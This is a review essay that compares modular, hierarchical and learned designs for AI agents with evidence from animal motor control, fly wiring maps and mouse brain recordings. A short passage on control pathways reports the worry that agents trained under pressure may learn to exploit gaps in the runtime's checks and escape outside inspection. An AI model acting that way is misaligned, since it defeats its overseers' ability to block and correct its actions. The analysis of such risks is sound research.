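The sums are over every possible problem f, and S is the share of new cases that a method gets right. Salatiello reasons that since no single bias suits every problem, good biases must be specific to particular problems, so engineers should build problem-specific modules instead of one uniform system.

But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and in the real world some problems are more common than others. Weather, for example, tends to persist. Suppose it never changes more than once in three days, which rules out sun-rain-sun and rain-sun-rain. The rule "tomorrow will be like today" is then right in four of the six remaining three-day sequences, and the opposite rule in only two. Over thirty days there are about a billion possible sequences, and hardly any have a simple pattern, so an average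 over all of them is a poor guide to a world where patterns are common.

The theorem also covers modular systems, so it gives no reason to prefer them. A set of specialised modules with a router that chooses among them is one more learning method, and over all possible problems it does no better than a uniform network.

Real problems may share so much structure that one general design suits most of them. LeCun, who also wants designed modules, seems to think so. He suggests transformers for several different jobs in his agent, including predicting how objects interact and judging whether a nut is on its screw. He also prefers one adaptable world model to a separate model for each situation, because knowledge from one task can then help with another. But with only one world model, his agent can work on only one task at a time.

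Salatiello's argument depends on a narrower claim, which may well be true, that real problems consist of smaller problems that recur in different combinations. In simulations Salatiello reviews, networks evolved modules when their overall task kept changing but the sub-tasks stayed the same, and they then adapted to new tasks faster. But nobody designed those modules, so the result supports leaving organisation to learning at least as much as it supports designing it.

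Salatiello's engineering reasons are more convincing. Engineers can upgrade, remove or reuse a module without rebuilding the whole system, and when one module fails the others may keep working. These are large advantages for whoever maintains the system, even if they don't make it learn faster.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks designers usually hinder progress in AI. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

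The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded with search, combined with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple shapes, but networks that learn their own features now do much better.

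Sutton's explanation rests mostly on the falling price of computation. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what they know. Over a slightly longer period, more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Built-in knowledge often makes a method too complicated to benefit. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve with computation almost without limit.

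The history is impressive, but nearly all of it concerns knowledge of a subject, such as chess openings or the sounds of speech. LeCun's modules contain very little such knowledge. He specifies that the agent will have a world model, but leaves the agent to learn that unsupported objects fall. Sutton also accepts that successful vision networks use convolution, a human-designed arrangement in which the same small filter scans every part of an image. Past failures are therefore strong evidence against designing what an agent knows, but less clear evidence against designing how it is organised.

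Sutton could reply that ideas about organisation are also guesses about how minds work. He warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, because the contents of minds are far too complex. A rule that an agent should plan at four levels, each twice as slow as the one below, looks like another such guess.

Computation gets cheaper every year, but an hour of practice with a real robot still takes an hour, and mistakes can damage the robot or its surroundings. LeCun designed his agent to need as few real-world actions as possible. If experience, rather than computation, is the bottleneck, built-in structure could keep its advantage for much longer than it did in chess.

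### An agent that makes its own levels

In the talk *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton proposes an agent that forms its own levels of organisation. OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. Options are a form of temporal abstraction, because the agent can choose the whole walk instead of choosing each step.

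The agent creates options in a repeating cycle:

1. It constructs features, which are signals that it computes from its experience. A household robot might have one for being at its charging point.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing about one of these features, while still taking account of the ordinary rewards it gains or loses on the way.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
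4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will lead and how much reward it will bring.
5. It plans with these models, choosing among whole options instead of single movements.

Planning shows which features are useful, and the agent can build further features from them. Repeating this process can produce more abstract options, with no limit fixed in advance. One option might last a second and another a week, which would suit the commuter better than equal intervals.

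OaK has more in common with LeCun's design than the essay might suggest. It too has a few designed parts, including one for perception and one for predicting the world, and it plans with a learned world model. The two differ in how much organisation they fix before learning starts. LeCun fixes the jobs of six modules and, in *H-JEPA*, the timescale of each level, whereas Sutton fixes a procedure for making new levels.

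Nobody has built the complete OaK agent. It would need neural networks that keep learning without losing earlier skills, and Sutton acknowledges that current methods can't do this reliably. OaK derives subgoals from features, which is an answer to the question LeCun left open. But an agent could construct a vast number of features, most of them useless, and the proposal depends on finding good ones fast enough.

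### Services and separable parts

A third group of writers doubts that advanced AI has to be one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services help to develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything people want, including AI research. None of this requires a single system that pursues its own goals over many years.

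One argument for services is that people already develop technology this way. A design service doesn't need ambitions of its own to produce a good design for a bridge. People can also ask several services for competing plans and use others to check them for faults.

*Decomposing Agency*, which owencb posted in 2024, applies a similar idea to the inside of an agent. It lists four things an agent needs: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to plan. Someone making tea wants a cup, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and can work out that they need to go downstairs and switch it on. These come together in a person, but different people can also supply them. A client can carry out a coach's plan, and a doctor can act for a patient in a coma, supplying everything except the patient's wishes.

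An AI system could therefore plan without having any goals beyond the one a user gives it. People can do something similar when they think about how a burglar would break into their house. The post leaves two important problems open. It might be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals, and passing information between separate parts adds overhead.

### A predictor joined to a runtime

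*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Sainburg and Weinreb, 2026) describes today's AI agents as assemblies of a learned predictor (the model) and an engineered runtime. The runtime sends the model a prompt with the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats the cycle until a stopping rule applies.

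The boundary between the model and the runtime has been called the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' separation of mind and body. The runtime holds the rules about permissions, memory, retries and stopping, and the model has access to them only if the runtime puts them into the prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for example, describes a coding agent in which the main agent can start helpers. The runtime gives each helper an empty history and shows it only the tools on that helper's list.

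According to Sainburg and Weinreb, brains work differently. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal upright and breathing. Slower systems choose between actions, and the cortex adds predictions that influence the older circuits without replacing them. Neurons in the spinal cord can control muscles without information about where the animal is going. Each system has its own internal state and its own way of learning, and dense connections between the systems continuously carry signals about arousal, bodily state and movement errors. Prediction arose in brains because it improved control, whereas developers of AI agents start with prediction and add control afterwards.

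The shortcut works because human text is a product of control. It records solutions that people found, conventions they settled on and mistakes they corrected, all of which would be hard to rediscover by trial and error. The cut also lets a model write a program and leave the calculation to a computer that does it reliably, and it lets developers log every request and block the dangerous ones.

The drawback is that everything relevant to control has to pass through a bottleneck of text or code. Designers of the runtime have to guess what information the model will need, and small changes in prompt format can alter its behaviour. A model can also look less capable than it is until someone improves the runtime, which makes its abilities hard to judge in advance. The reasoning a model writes down may look like an explanation of its actions but doesn't always reflect what produced them.

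Sainburg and Weinreb don't conclude that AI should copy the brain, since some of the brain's organisation may be an accident of evolution. They also don't measure how much the bottleneck limits an agent. The bottleneck plausibly matters a lot for catching a ball and very little for booking a flight.

### Three places to put control

Sainburg and Weinreb distinguish three pathways by where control lies. In **bounded services**, people keep the power to act, and the AI forecasts, checks or advises. Sainburg and Weinreb place Drexler's services here, along with Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world without acting in it. This pathway limits what the AI can do directly, but a persuasive adviser can still influence events, and people who usually get good advice may stop checking it.

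**Cartesian agents** divide control between the model and the runtime. Developers can build them quickly and improve the parts separately, but the agents are sensitive to details of the runtime, and their small errors can compound over long tasks.

**Integrated agents** learn more of their own control, including when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from a mistake. LeCun's agent has modules but belongs here because it learns how most of them work together. Integrated agents might cope better with disturbances, since they learn from the consequences of their own actions. But varied experience is hard to collect, and outsiders have fewer points at which to inspect or block a decision.

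The boundaries between the pathways are already shifting. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, so a model can learn when to stop or retry, which used to be set by rules in the runtime. Sainburg and Weinreb expect this shift to continue unless someone deliberately resists it. They think it will improve performance but weaken outside control, partly because an agent under strong pressure to succeed may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. If they are right, assembly could be a stage on the way to the learned organisation that Sutton favours.

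*Critique of Agent Model* (2026), a position paper by Eric Xing and collaborators, makes internal control part of the definition of agency. It calls a system "agentic" if its goals, identity, decisions, self-regulation and learning depend on external software, and "agentive" if it has internalised them. This settles by definition something that experiments could test. The claim would be more useful as a prediction that systems with internal control recover better from interference.

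### The same model in different runtimes

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose developers gave the model specially designed commands for finding, editing and testing code. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems in a test called SWE-bench at the first attempt. We can't tell from that figure alone how much difference the runtime made, because we would also need to know how well the same model would have done with ordinary commands.

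A more direct comparison would give one model the same tasks in two runtimes. Suppose it solved half of them in the first and nearly all of them in the second. Anyone who saw only the first score would underestimate what the model could do, as Sainburg and Weinreb warn.

Such a result would depend on the model as well as the second runtime, since a runtime can't solve the tasks alone. Both runs would keep the boundary between model and runtime, so the result wouldn't show that agents need to dissolve it. And if the tasks were short ones on a computer, even a perfect score wouldn't show how much the bottleneck matters for an agent that has to balance a body or pursue a goal for months.

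### What the views disagree about

Some of these disagreements are about priorities, such as how much performance to give up for easier oversight. Others are about facts:

- **How separate are the parts of a brain?** Salatiello emphasises specialised modules that work largely on their own, whereas Sainburg and Weinreb emphasise how tightly the brain's systems are connected. Engineers who copy the brain need to know which description fits which parts.
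- **What organisation does training produce by itself?** If uniform networks develop specialised parts and useful levels of abstraction, designers have less reason to build them in.
- **Do built-in modules and levels help when data and computation are equal?** LeCun and Salatiello expect them to. On Sutton's view, any advantage should shrink as computation grows.
- **Do the lower levels have to adapt for themselves?** Bennett thinks that a system adapts poorly if they can't. LeCun's lower levels find their own means but receive all their goals from above, and many of the tools in a runtime don't adapt at all.
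- **Can a system correct its parts' mistakes fast enough to finish a long task?** Bodies do this with parts that repair themselves. Assembled agents rely on checks and retries that people design.
- **When do many parts amount to one agent?** Drexler expects services to remain separate tools, while Levin thinks that cells become a larger agent by sharing signals. A large enough collection of services that exchange information might do the same, even if nobody intended it.

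## How modular and hierarchical brains are

Salatiello disagrees with Sainburg and Weinreb about how separate the parts of a brain are. For the control of movement, a direct way to investigate this is to remove part of an animal's nervous system and see what the animal can still do. Physiologists have done this since the nineteenth century, and by the 1870s the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson was describing the nervous system as a hierarchy of three evolutionary levels.

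A cat can lose a surprising amount of its brain and still walk. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) reviews these experiments and compares them with the methods engineers use to control simulated bodies.

### What the lower levels can do alone

The spinal cord contains the motor neurons that make the muscles of the trunk and limbs contract. If an experimenter cuts its connection to the brain, the cord still responds to signals from the body and can move several joints in a coordinated sequence. Some of its circuits, known as central pattern generators, produce the rhythm of walking without instructions from the brain.

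Evidence that the rhythm is built in comes from "fictive" walking, in which an immobilised animal's motor neurons fire in the pattern of walking while its legs stay still. *Hind limb motoneurons activity during fictive locomotion or scratching* describes experiments on 16 cats that had lost their cortex and parts of the thalamus, a structure beneath it. After the experimenters applied a drug to the top of the spinal cord, light pressure on the ear could start the pattern of walking or scratching. Since the legs never moved, sensations from one step can't have triggered the next. These cats still had a brainstem, so only the experiments on severed cords show that the cord can produce such patterns by itself.

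*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* points out that the spinal cord also gives the brain a simpler system to control, because the cord handles fast feedback from the muscles. The body and cord together are closer to linear than the body alone, so doubling a command comes closer to doubling its effect.

A decerebrate animal has lost its cerebrum, including the cortex and the structures just beneath it, but keeps its brainstem. Depending on where the surgeon cuts, a decerebrate cat walks either spontaneously or only when an experimenter stimulates certain cells in the brainstem. The spinal cord can create the rhythm of walking, and these cells regulate walking and coordinate movements across the body, using signals from the senses and from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

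Decorticate animals have lost only the cortex. After a recovery period, decorticate cats and dogs often behave in ways that look normal. David Rioch, who reviewed early work on these cats, described one that walked into a corner and kept pushing its head against the wall, escaping only by accident. Some days later, it would turn aside after bumping into something or just touching it with its whiskers. The cat may have learned to do this, or its brain may have been recovering from the operation.

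The evidence of learning is better in rats. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Oakley removed 98.8% of rats' neocortex, which makes up most of their cortex, and trained them to run through an apparatus with doors for food. They completed the preliminary training, in which all the doors looked alike, in no more trials than normal rats.

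According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, rats missing nearly all their neocortex still feed, groom, swim and fight, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Male rats with the cortex removed can even mate and father pups. So the lower levels of the brain can produce whole behaviours, but seem to need the cortex to fit them to the situation.

Several structures below the cortex also help control behaviour. Merel and colleagues cite evidence that the basal ganglia, deep in the cerebrum, select which behaviour to perform and learn from the results, while the cerebellum learns to coordinate the movements. The hypothalamus registers needs such as hunger, and stimulating it can make an animal want to do particular things. If a goal is a state that a system works to reach, an animal without a cortex still has goals.

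These experiments show what the remaining parts can do, which is not always what they do in a healthy animal. An intact cat's cortex may take part in ordinary walking even though a cat can walk without it, and the lower levels have time to take over in the weeks after surgery.

### What the cortex adds

In the late nineteenth century, Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier got results that seemed to conflict. Goltz's animals, which were not primates, still behaved fairly normally without a cortex. Ferrier removed only the motor cortex from a monkey, and the monkey was partly paralysed. People who have strokes in the motor cortex are also partly paralysed at first, and later recover much of their movement but not their fine motor skills.

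The explanation appears to be that species differ in how much they depend on the cortex. Monkeys and humans have many more direct connections from the cortex to the spinal cord than cats do. These connections bypass the levels in between and help monkeys and humans guide their fingers by sight and touch.

Experiments on rodents have shown more precisely what the motor cortex does. Cooling a small area of it stopped rats from grasping food pellets properly until the area warmed up again. This is good evidence of functional specialisation, because the loss was specific and reversible. In another experiment, rodents with damage to the motor cortex on both sides had no significant difficulty crossing a simple obstacle course while it stayed still. When parts of the course occasionally moved, they couldn't adapt their movements quickly enough.

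The second result matters for agency, which depends partly on how much disturbance a system can absorb. An animal's lower levels can handle many ordinary disturbances, such as uneven ground, on their own. The cortex matters most when something unexpected happens and the usual correction won't work. The animal then needs what the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein called "dexterity", the ability to find a movement that solves the problem in any situation.

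### Why a controller might have levels

Merel and colleagues compare two ways of controlling a body. A flat controller feeds every signal into one network, which sends commands directly to the muscles. In their simplest hierarchical controller, the lower level receives signals about the body's position and sends commands to the muscles. The upper level also receives visual signals and information about the task, but it can only adjust what the lower level does, for example by sending it a command to turn left.

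They list six principles behind such designs. The first is information factorisation, which means giving each part only some of the information. Suppose the legs send ten signals, each either on or off. A walking controller that receives only these has 1,024 possible situations to deal with. If it also receives ten such signals from the eyes, it has over a million. The controller without the eye signals should therefore need less practice. It should also work equally well in a different room, because it never depended on what the room looked like.

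The upper level can benefit from having less information too. If it doesn't deal with the details of each joint, it can set a goal that many different movements would achieve and leave the choice of movement to the level below. The body can then reach a fixed goal by variable means, which is what William James is supposed to have meant by intelligence.

Partial autonomy means that a lower level can keep working without input from above. A walking controller might go straight ahead by default and correct its own balance, while the upper level monitors for problems and searches for something to hold on to after a slip. This is delegation in the sense used here, and the decorticate cats are the best evidence for it. However, partial autonomy doesn't require the lower level to learn. Human walking seems to be partly innate, and a spinal circuit can correct a stumble by following a fixed rule.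 Evidence that the spinal cord regulates itself therefore doesn't settle whether Bennett is right that lower levels need to adapt.

Planning a new movement from scratch takes a lot of computation. In amortised control, once a system has found a good movement, it can train a faster subsystem to reproduce it without planning it again. Merel and colleagues suggest that the habitual movements of cats whose cortex has been removed reflect this principle.

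Separating timescales, a form of temporal abstraction, makes it easier to plan far ahead. Suppose a lower level chooses between two commands every hundredth of a second. Over ten seconds it makes 1,000 choices, and the number of possible sequences has 302 digits. An upper level that chooses between two directions once a second has only 1,024 sequences to consider over the same period. The upper level gives up precise control, so this works only if the lower level can handle what happens during each second.

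The remaining principles are multi-joint coordination and modular objectives. In multi-joint coordination, the controller activates whole patterns of movement instead of separate joints. With modular objectives, different parts learn from different signals. For example, a walking controller could learn from how well it stays on its assigned course, which it can measure at every step, while the upper level learns from whether the journey succeeded.

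The match between these principles and the anatomy is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence for either. Merel and colleagues took the principles from AI research, some of which had drawn on neuroscience, and then used them to interpret the brain. The experiments show that lower levels are partly autonomous, but finding out whether this is why animals learn movements so efficiently would require a comparison with a flat controller of similar size.

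### The wiring of a whole fly

Researchers now have a wiring diagram of much of a fruit fly's nervous system, including its brain and its nerve cord, which does a similar job to a spinal cord. No one has a complete diagram of a mammal's brain and spinal cord. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025) cut the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fly into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and reconstructed the neurons. By the time *Nature* published the final version in June 2026, 155 people had spent the equivalent of almost 39 years correcting errors in the reconstruction of about 160,000 neurons.

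To estimate how strongly one neuron can affect another, the researchers imagined injecting a steady signal and following it through the network. In outline:

r = s + W r

Here, s is the injected signal and r is the response of every neuron once the signal has settled. Each weight in the table W is the share of one neuron's input synapses that comes from another neuron. If neuron A supplies 20% of B's input and B supplies 10% of C's, a signal of 1 in A produces 0.2 in B and 0.02 in C, ignoring any other routes. The researchers then took the logarithm, which turns these multiplications into additions, so the final score falls fairly steadily with each extra step between two neurons.

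They looked especially at effectors, the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs. The strongest influence on an effector usually comes from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The neurons that move the fly's throat, for example, respond most to sensors in the throat, and moving the throat changes what those sensors detect. This local loop can correct a movement with very little delay. More distant sensors have a weaker influence. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, could slow swallowing as the crop fills.

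Neurons that run up and down between the brain and cord link these loops over longer distances. Bates and colleagues grouped these neurons by their connections and found that they could match most groups to a behaviour, such as walking, feeding, grooming or escaping from a threat. The escape group receives signals from neurons that detect approaching objects, and it influences the legs, the wings, and glands that probably release the energy needed for flight.

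The Transmitter's *New connectomes fly beyond the brain* describes a similar, smaller-scale example in the fly's leg. An earlier map covered 69 motor neurons for the leg and more than 200,000 synapses onto them from 1,546 other neurons. The motor neurons form modules, and the fly controls each module as a unit, so the brain doesn't have to send a separate signal to each neuron.

The groups are far from isolated, though. Bates and colleagues also used an algorithm to divide the whole nervous system into 13 networks, with as many connections as possible inside each network and as few as possible between them. The networks with the most influence over the effectors still had connections in both directions with nearly all the others. Such an algorithm will produce groups in almost any wiring diagram, so measures such as Newman's Q need to be compared with those for random networks.

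About 1,300 neurons run down from the fly's brain to its nerve cord and about 1,800 run up, while the fly has only about 1,000 effectors. The brain would hardly need so many if it sent the cord only a few broad commands, such as "walk" or "turn left". Bates and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons let the fly combine its effectors in many slightly different ways. The brain therefore seems to delegate some control to the cord while also sending it many detailed signals.

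Control also runs upwards. One neuron from the brain makes the fly extend its legs to land. When the legs touch the surface, their sensors activate a neuron running up from the cord, which could then shut off the landing command. Groups of neurons for different behaviours also influence one another, as when a threat interrupts walking. Much of the fly's wiring looks like a heterarchy, an arrangement with several sources of control and no permanent top.

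Unlike the other 11 networks, the olfactory network and the central complex, which the fly uses for navigation, have little influence on the effectors. Bates and colleagues call them supervisory, because they seem to adjust behaviour that other circuits produce. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, said it was something of a mystery how cognitive regions with such weak connections could affect behaviour so much.

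That mystery is a good reason to be cautious about the scores. They measure wiring and don't distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it. In the published map, researchers have identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of synapses, though the connections between known types of cell agree well with earlier maps. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that anatomy may not always predict behaviour, and researchers have already found mismatches between the two in flies and roundworms. To show that supervisory regions aren't essential, someone would have to disable them, as physiologists did with the cortex of cats.

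### Signals throughout the mouse brain

Recordings of brain activity seem at first to contradict the idea that brains have specialised parts. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice doing the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the patch to the centre. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible, but for stretches of trials it appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mice could also guess from experience. They were right on 81% of all trials, and on 59% of those with no visible patch.

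The laboratories inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas. The processing software identified 621,733 units, some of which combined signals from several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 met strict criteria for being a single neuron, and the main analysis covered 201 areas that had enough of these single neurons.

Information about what the mouse saw was fairly localised. With the mouse's choice held constant, the side on which the patch appeared affected the firing of only 0.5% of neurons. These neurons were most common in visual areas, where they made up at most about 10%. The signal arrived in a clear order. In the part of the thalamus that receives input from the eyes, the difference in response between left and right patches reached 70% of its peak after about 34 milliseconds. This took 42 milliseconds in the primary visual cortex, 57 and 78 in two further visual areas, and 100 to 120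 in several midbrain and hindbrain areas.

Signals related to the mouse's choice were much more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, with weaker ones across much of the cortex. Once the wheel was moving, the researchers could estimate its speed from activity in 163 of the 201 areas. Activity in nearly every area also differed between rewards and errors, although much of that difference probably came from the mouse licking up the water.

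Meshulam and colleagues conclude that these results rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems produces a given behaviour. That seems too strong. Suppose one small area made every decision and sent a copy to the rest of the brain so that other areas could prepare for the movement. The choice would then show up in almost every area, though nearly all of them had no part in making it. The researchers themselves say they can't tell from their data whether different systems make specific contributions, and they cite earlier studies in which silencing an area that seemed to be involved had little effect on behaviour.

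The recordings do show that few parts of a mouse's brain lack information about what the animal is doing. This counts against the idea that modules are completely isolated from one another. It is compatible with Simon's definition, because weak links between modules can still carry important signals. A brain region can therefore specialise in one job and still receive information about the animal's behaviour.

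The recordings are harder to reconcile with the idea that the brain sees first, then decides in the cortex, then sends commands to simpler structures that carry them out. Areas of the hindbrain carried information about the patch as well as the choice, and their activity built up as the decision approached. Researchers could test whether these areas help make the decision by silencing them just before the mouse turns the wheel.

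### A shallow brain

In the usual account of vision, areas of the cortex are ordered by abstraction. Lower areas represent edges, higher areas represent shapes and faces, and each area passes its results up to the next. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, accept that this order exists but argue that the account leaves out much of what the cortex does.

The "shallow brain hypothesis" proposes that, in relation to the brainstem, the whole cortex resembles one layer of many units working in parallel. The main evidence is anatomical. Every area of the cortex, whether high or low in the hierarchy, has direct connections to and from structures beneath the cortex.

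In the control of eye movements, for example, the primary visual cortex can influence where the eyes go without sending signals through higher cortical areas. The usual account describes a signal passing from the primary visual cortex to the parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field, the highest of the three. But each of these areas also exchanges signals with the thalamus and has its own connection to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to move the eyes.

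Some experiments suggest that such shortcuts are important. Suzuki and colleagues cite work in which animals could not learn to blink in response to something they saw without the neurons that run directly from the primary visual cortex to the brainstem. Similar neurons in the lowest area for touch were crucial for detecting things with the whiskers. In both cases, an area that supposedly just passes information upwards contributed directly to behaviour.

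A shallow arrangement could be faster, since signals would cross fewer synapses. It might also make learning easier, because when an action succeeds, the brain could strengthen the connections from the cortex to the basal ganglia without adjusting a long chain of areas. But as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't explain how the cortex learns to recognise faces.

How shallow the brain is also depends on whether we count the structure inside its units. The cortex contains columns of cells that extend through its thickness, and Suzuki and colleagues describe each column as a sophisticated network that may contain a small hierarchy of its own. They also cite work that approximated a single neuron with an artificial network of five to eight layers.

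Suzuki and colleagues contrast the brain with deep learning, in which they say only the highest layer provides the output. This describes transformers poorly, because their running representation can carry contributions from early blocks to the output largely unchanged. A transformer may therefore be shallower than its number of blocks suggests. But all these contributions go to a single output, whereas the cortex sends outputs to many separate structures, several of which can start a movement.

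The hypothesis predicts that when a task requires combining a simple feature, such as the angle of a line, with a complex one, such as a face, the brain combines them below the cortex. If experiments show that this usually happens in the higher cortical areas instead, the traditional hierarchy plays a larger role than Suzuki and colleagues think.

### Is the cortex a general learner?

Even if the brain has many specialised parts, the cortex might be much more uniform. Suzuki and colleagues describe the human cortex as about 100,000 columns, each with around 10,000 cells. If these columns differ mostly in their connections, the cortex could be a general learning system that develops its specialised areas through experience. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to train one uniform network and let it organise itself.

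One test of modularity is whether one part of the cortex can take over from another. In 1937, the psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang reported removing half the cortex from newborn rats and later training them to run a maze for food. According to *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind*, Tsang concluded that each part of the cortex has general functions as well as local ones, and that the remaining parts reorganise after damage. The results also supported the idea that losing cortex in infancy does much less harm than losing it in adulthood.

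This is limited evidence for general learning. The operations always damaged the rats' field of vision, so the rest of the cortex didn't replace everything. Maze learning is also a poor test of specialisation, because a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, and may be able to switch between them. In adult humans, a stroke in the motor cortex can cause a lasting loss of fine movement, which shows how hard it can be for other areas to take over.

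Even if the columns of the cortex are similar, the brain isn't a uniform network. The areas of the cortex develop with different connections to the rest of the brain, and Suzuki and colleagues cite evidence that direct inputs from the thalamus provide a scaffold for the hierarchy of visual areas. The cortex also develops on top of a spinal cord that can produce the rhythm of walking and a hypothalamus that registers hunger, so even if it is a general learner, it starts with a great deal of organisation already in place. The cortex may be evidence that specialised areas can come from learning, but not that learning would be enough without these older parts.

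### Which kind of hierarchy

The different kinds of evidence support different senses of "module" and "hierarchy".

| Evidence | What it implies about modules | What it implies about hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals without a cortex or cerebrum | Lower parts can do whole jobs alone | Upper levels modify behaviour that lower levels can produce |
| Damage to or cooling of the motor cortex | One part is needed for grasping and for quick adjustments | Upper levels matter most in unexpected situations, and more in primates |
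| Wiring of the fly | Groups of neurons match behaviours but have many outside links | Command runs down, up and sideways |
| Recordings from mice | Few areas are cut off from information about actions | Visual signals arrive in stages, while choices appear widely |
| Connections between the cortex and the structures below it | Many similar units work in parallel | Areas differ in abstraction, but low ones can act directly |

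The ordering by command has the best support, as long as command means adjusting or overriding what lower levels do. Upper levels also depend on lower ones far more than the reverse, which a simple list of connections would not show. For example, a cat can walk without its cortex, but the cortex can't make the cat walk without the spinal cord.

By contrast, in an AI agent that joins a language model to a runtime, the runtime has nothing useful to do without the model. If the model's output became meaningless, a typical runtime could retry or give up, whereas a decorticate cat would go on looking for food. This difference appears when the top level fails, and we can infer little from it about how well either system performs when everything works.

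## What organisation uniform networks acquire in training

A uniform network begins training with random weights and no division of labour among its units. Training changes every weight, and nobody decides what each part will do. The trained network might have parts as distinct as those of a brain, or every part might contribute to everything the network does.

Three claims about such parts are easy to confuse. A part is specialised if disabling it damages some abilities and spares others. It is separable if it can keep doing its job while the rest of the system changes. It has a goal of its own if it works to reach or restore some state. A car's headlights are specialised and separable, since a mechanic can replace them, but they have no goals. The car's cruise control has the goal of holding a certain speed. The thin strip that serves as a hinge in a one-piece plastic lunchbox is specialised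 but not separable, since nobody could take it out and use it in another box.

Finding information inside a network doesn't establish any of these claims. A warm bonnet shows that a car's engine has been running, but cooling the bonnet won't stop the engine. Researchers therefore have to change what they find and see whether the network's behaviour changes too.

### Making tea without a hierarchy

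Making tea or coffee involves subtasks, such as adding sugar, and each subtask consists of single actions, such as picking up a spoon. Many psychologists have assumed that the mind contains a matching hierarchy. In Cooper and Shallice's 2000 model, a unit for making coffee activates units for the subtasks, which activate units for the actions.

Botvinick and Plaut's *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004) described a network that worked without such units. Its middle layer had 50 interconnected units, so the activity at each step influenced the next. The inputs described the object the network was looking at and the object it was holding. The outputs were actions such as pouring, stirring or looking at the spoon. The network was trained to produce the next action in a 37-step coffee routine and a 20-step tea routine. It then chose all its own actions in 300 test runs and made no mistakes.

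This is hard because the current scene often doesn't determine the next action. A cup of coffee looks the same whether or not it already contains sugar. People also add sugar to tea and coffee in the same way, but only the coffee gets cream.

To find out how the network kept track of its task, Botvinick and Plaut plotted the changing activity of its 50 units as a path in two dimensions. While the network was adding sugar, the path had nearly the same shape whether it was making coffee or tea, but its position shifted slightly. The shape reflected the subtask and the shift reflected the larger task, so the same units carried information about both levels at once.

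A network that shares units between routines can keep the routines distinct and still represent what they have in common. Suppose a waiter has three regular customers, who take their coffee with no sugar, one spoonful and two. A model with one unit for adding sugar can't vary the amount, and a model with a separate unit for each amount doesn't represent how similar the routines are. A retrained version of the network made all three coffees without errors, and its activity followed similar paths wherever the routines had steps in common.

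Botvinick and Plaut also added random noise to the signals that carried the network's state from one step to the next. The network then made errors like those of distracted people and, with more noise, like those of patients whose brain damage makes it hard to use objects in sequence. The network therefore depended on this state, but the noise affected information about every level at once, so the experiment didn't identify any part of the network that had a single job.

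The network also led to the prediction that the effect of an interruption would depend on when it came within a subtask. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed this in people who made coffee repeatedly and were often interrupted.

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with further simulations that raised problems for the network. They defended the view that people explicitly represent routines and goals, and that these representations cause behaviour. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* similarly objects that people don't learn routines as the network did, and that the network can't explain why human behaviour is directed at goals. There is also some evidence from people. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine when circumstances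 changed, so they weren't relying only on which steps usually go together.

The objection about goals matters most for agency. The network could take sugar from a packet or a bowl, but it had seen both in training. If both ran out, a person who wanted sweet coffee might look for honey. Learning only which action comes next wouldn't lead a network to do that. The network's success shows that hierarchical behaviour doesn't require a hierarchical architecture, but a system can follow a routine with several levels without having a goal at any of them.

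### Why modules emerge

In the coffee network, the same units carried information about different levels. Under some conditions, networks divide into modules instead, and Salatiello reviews studies of three such conditions.

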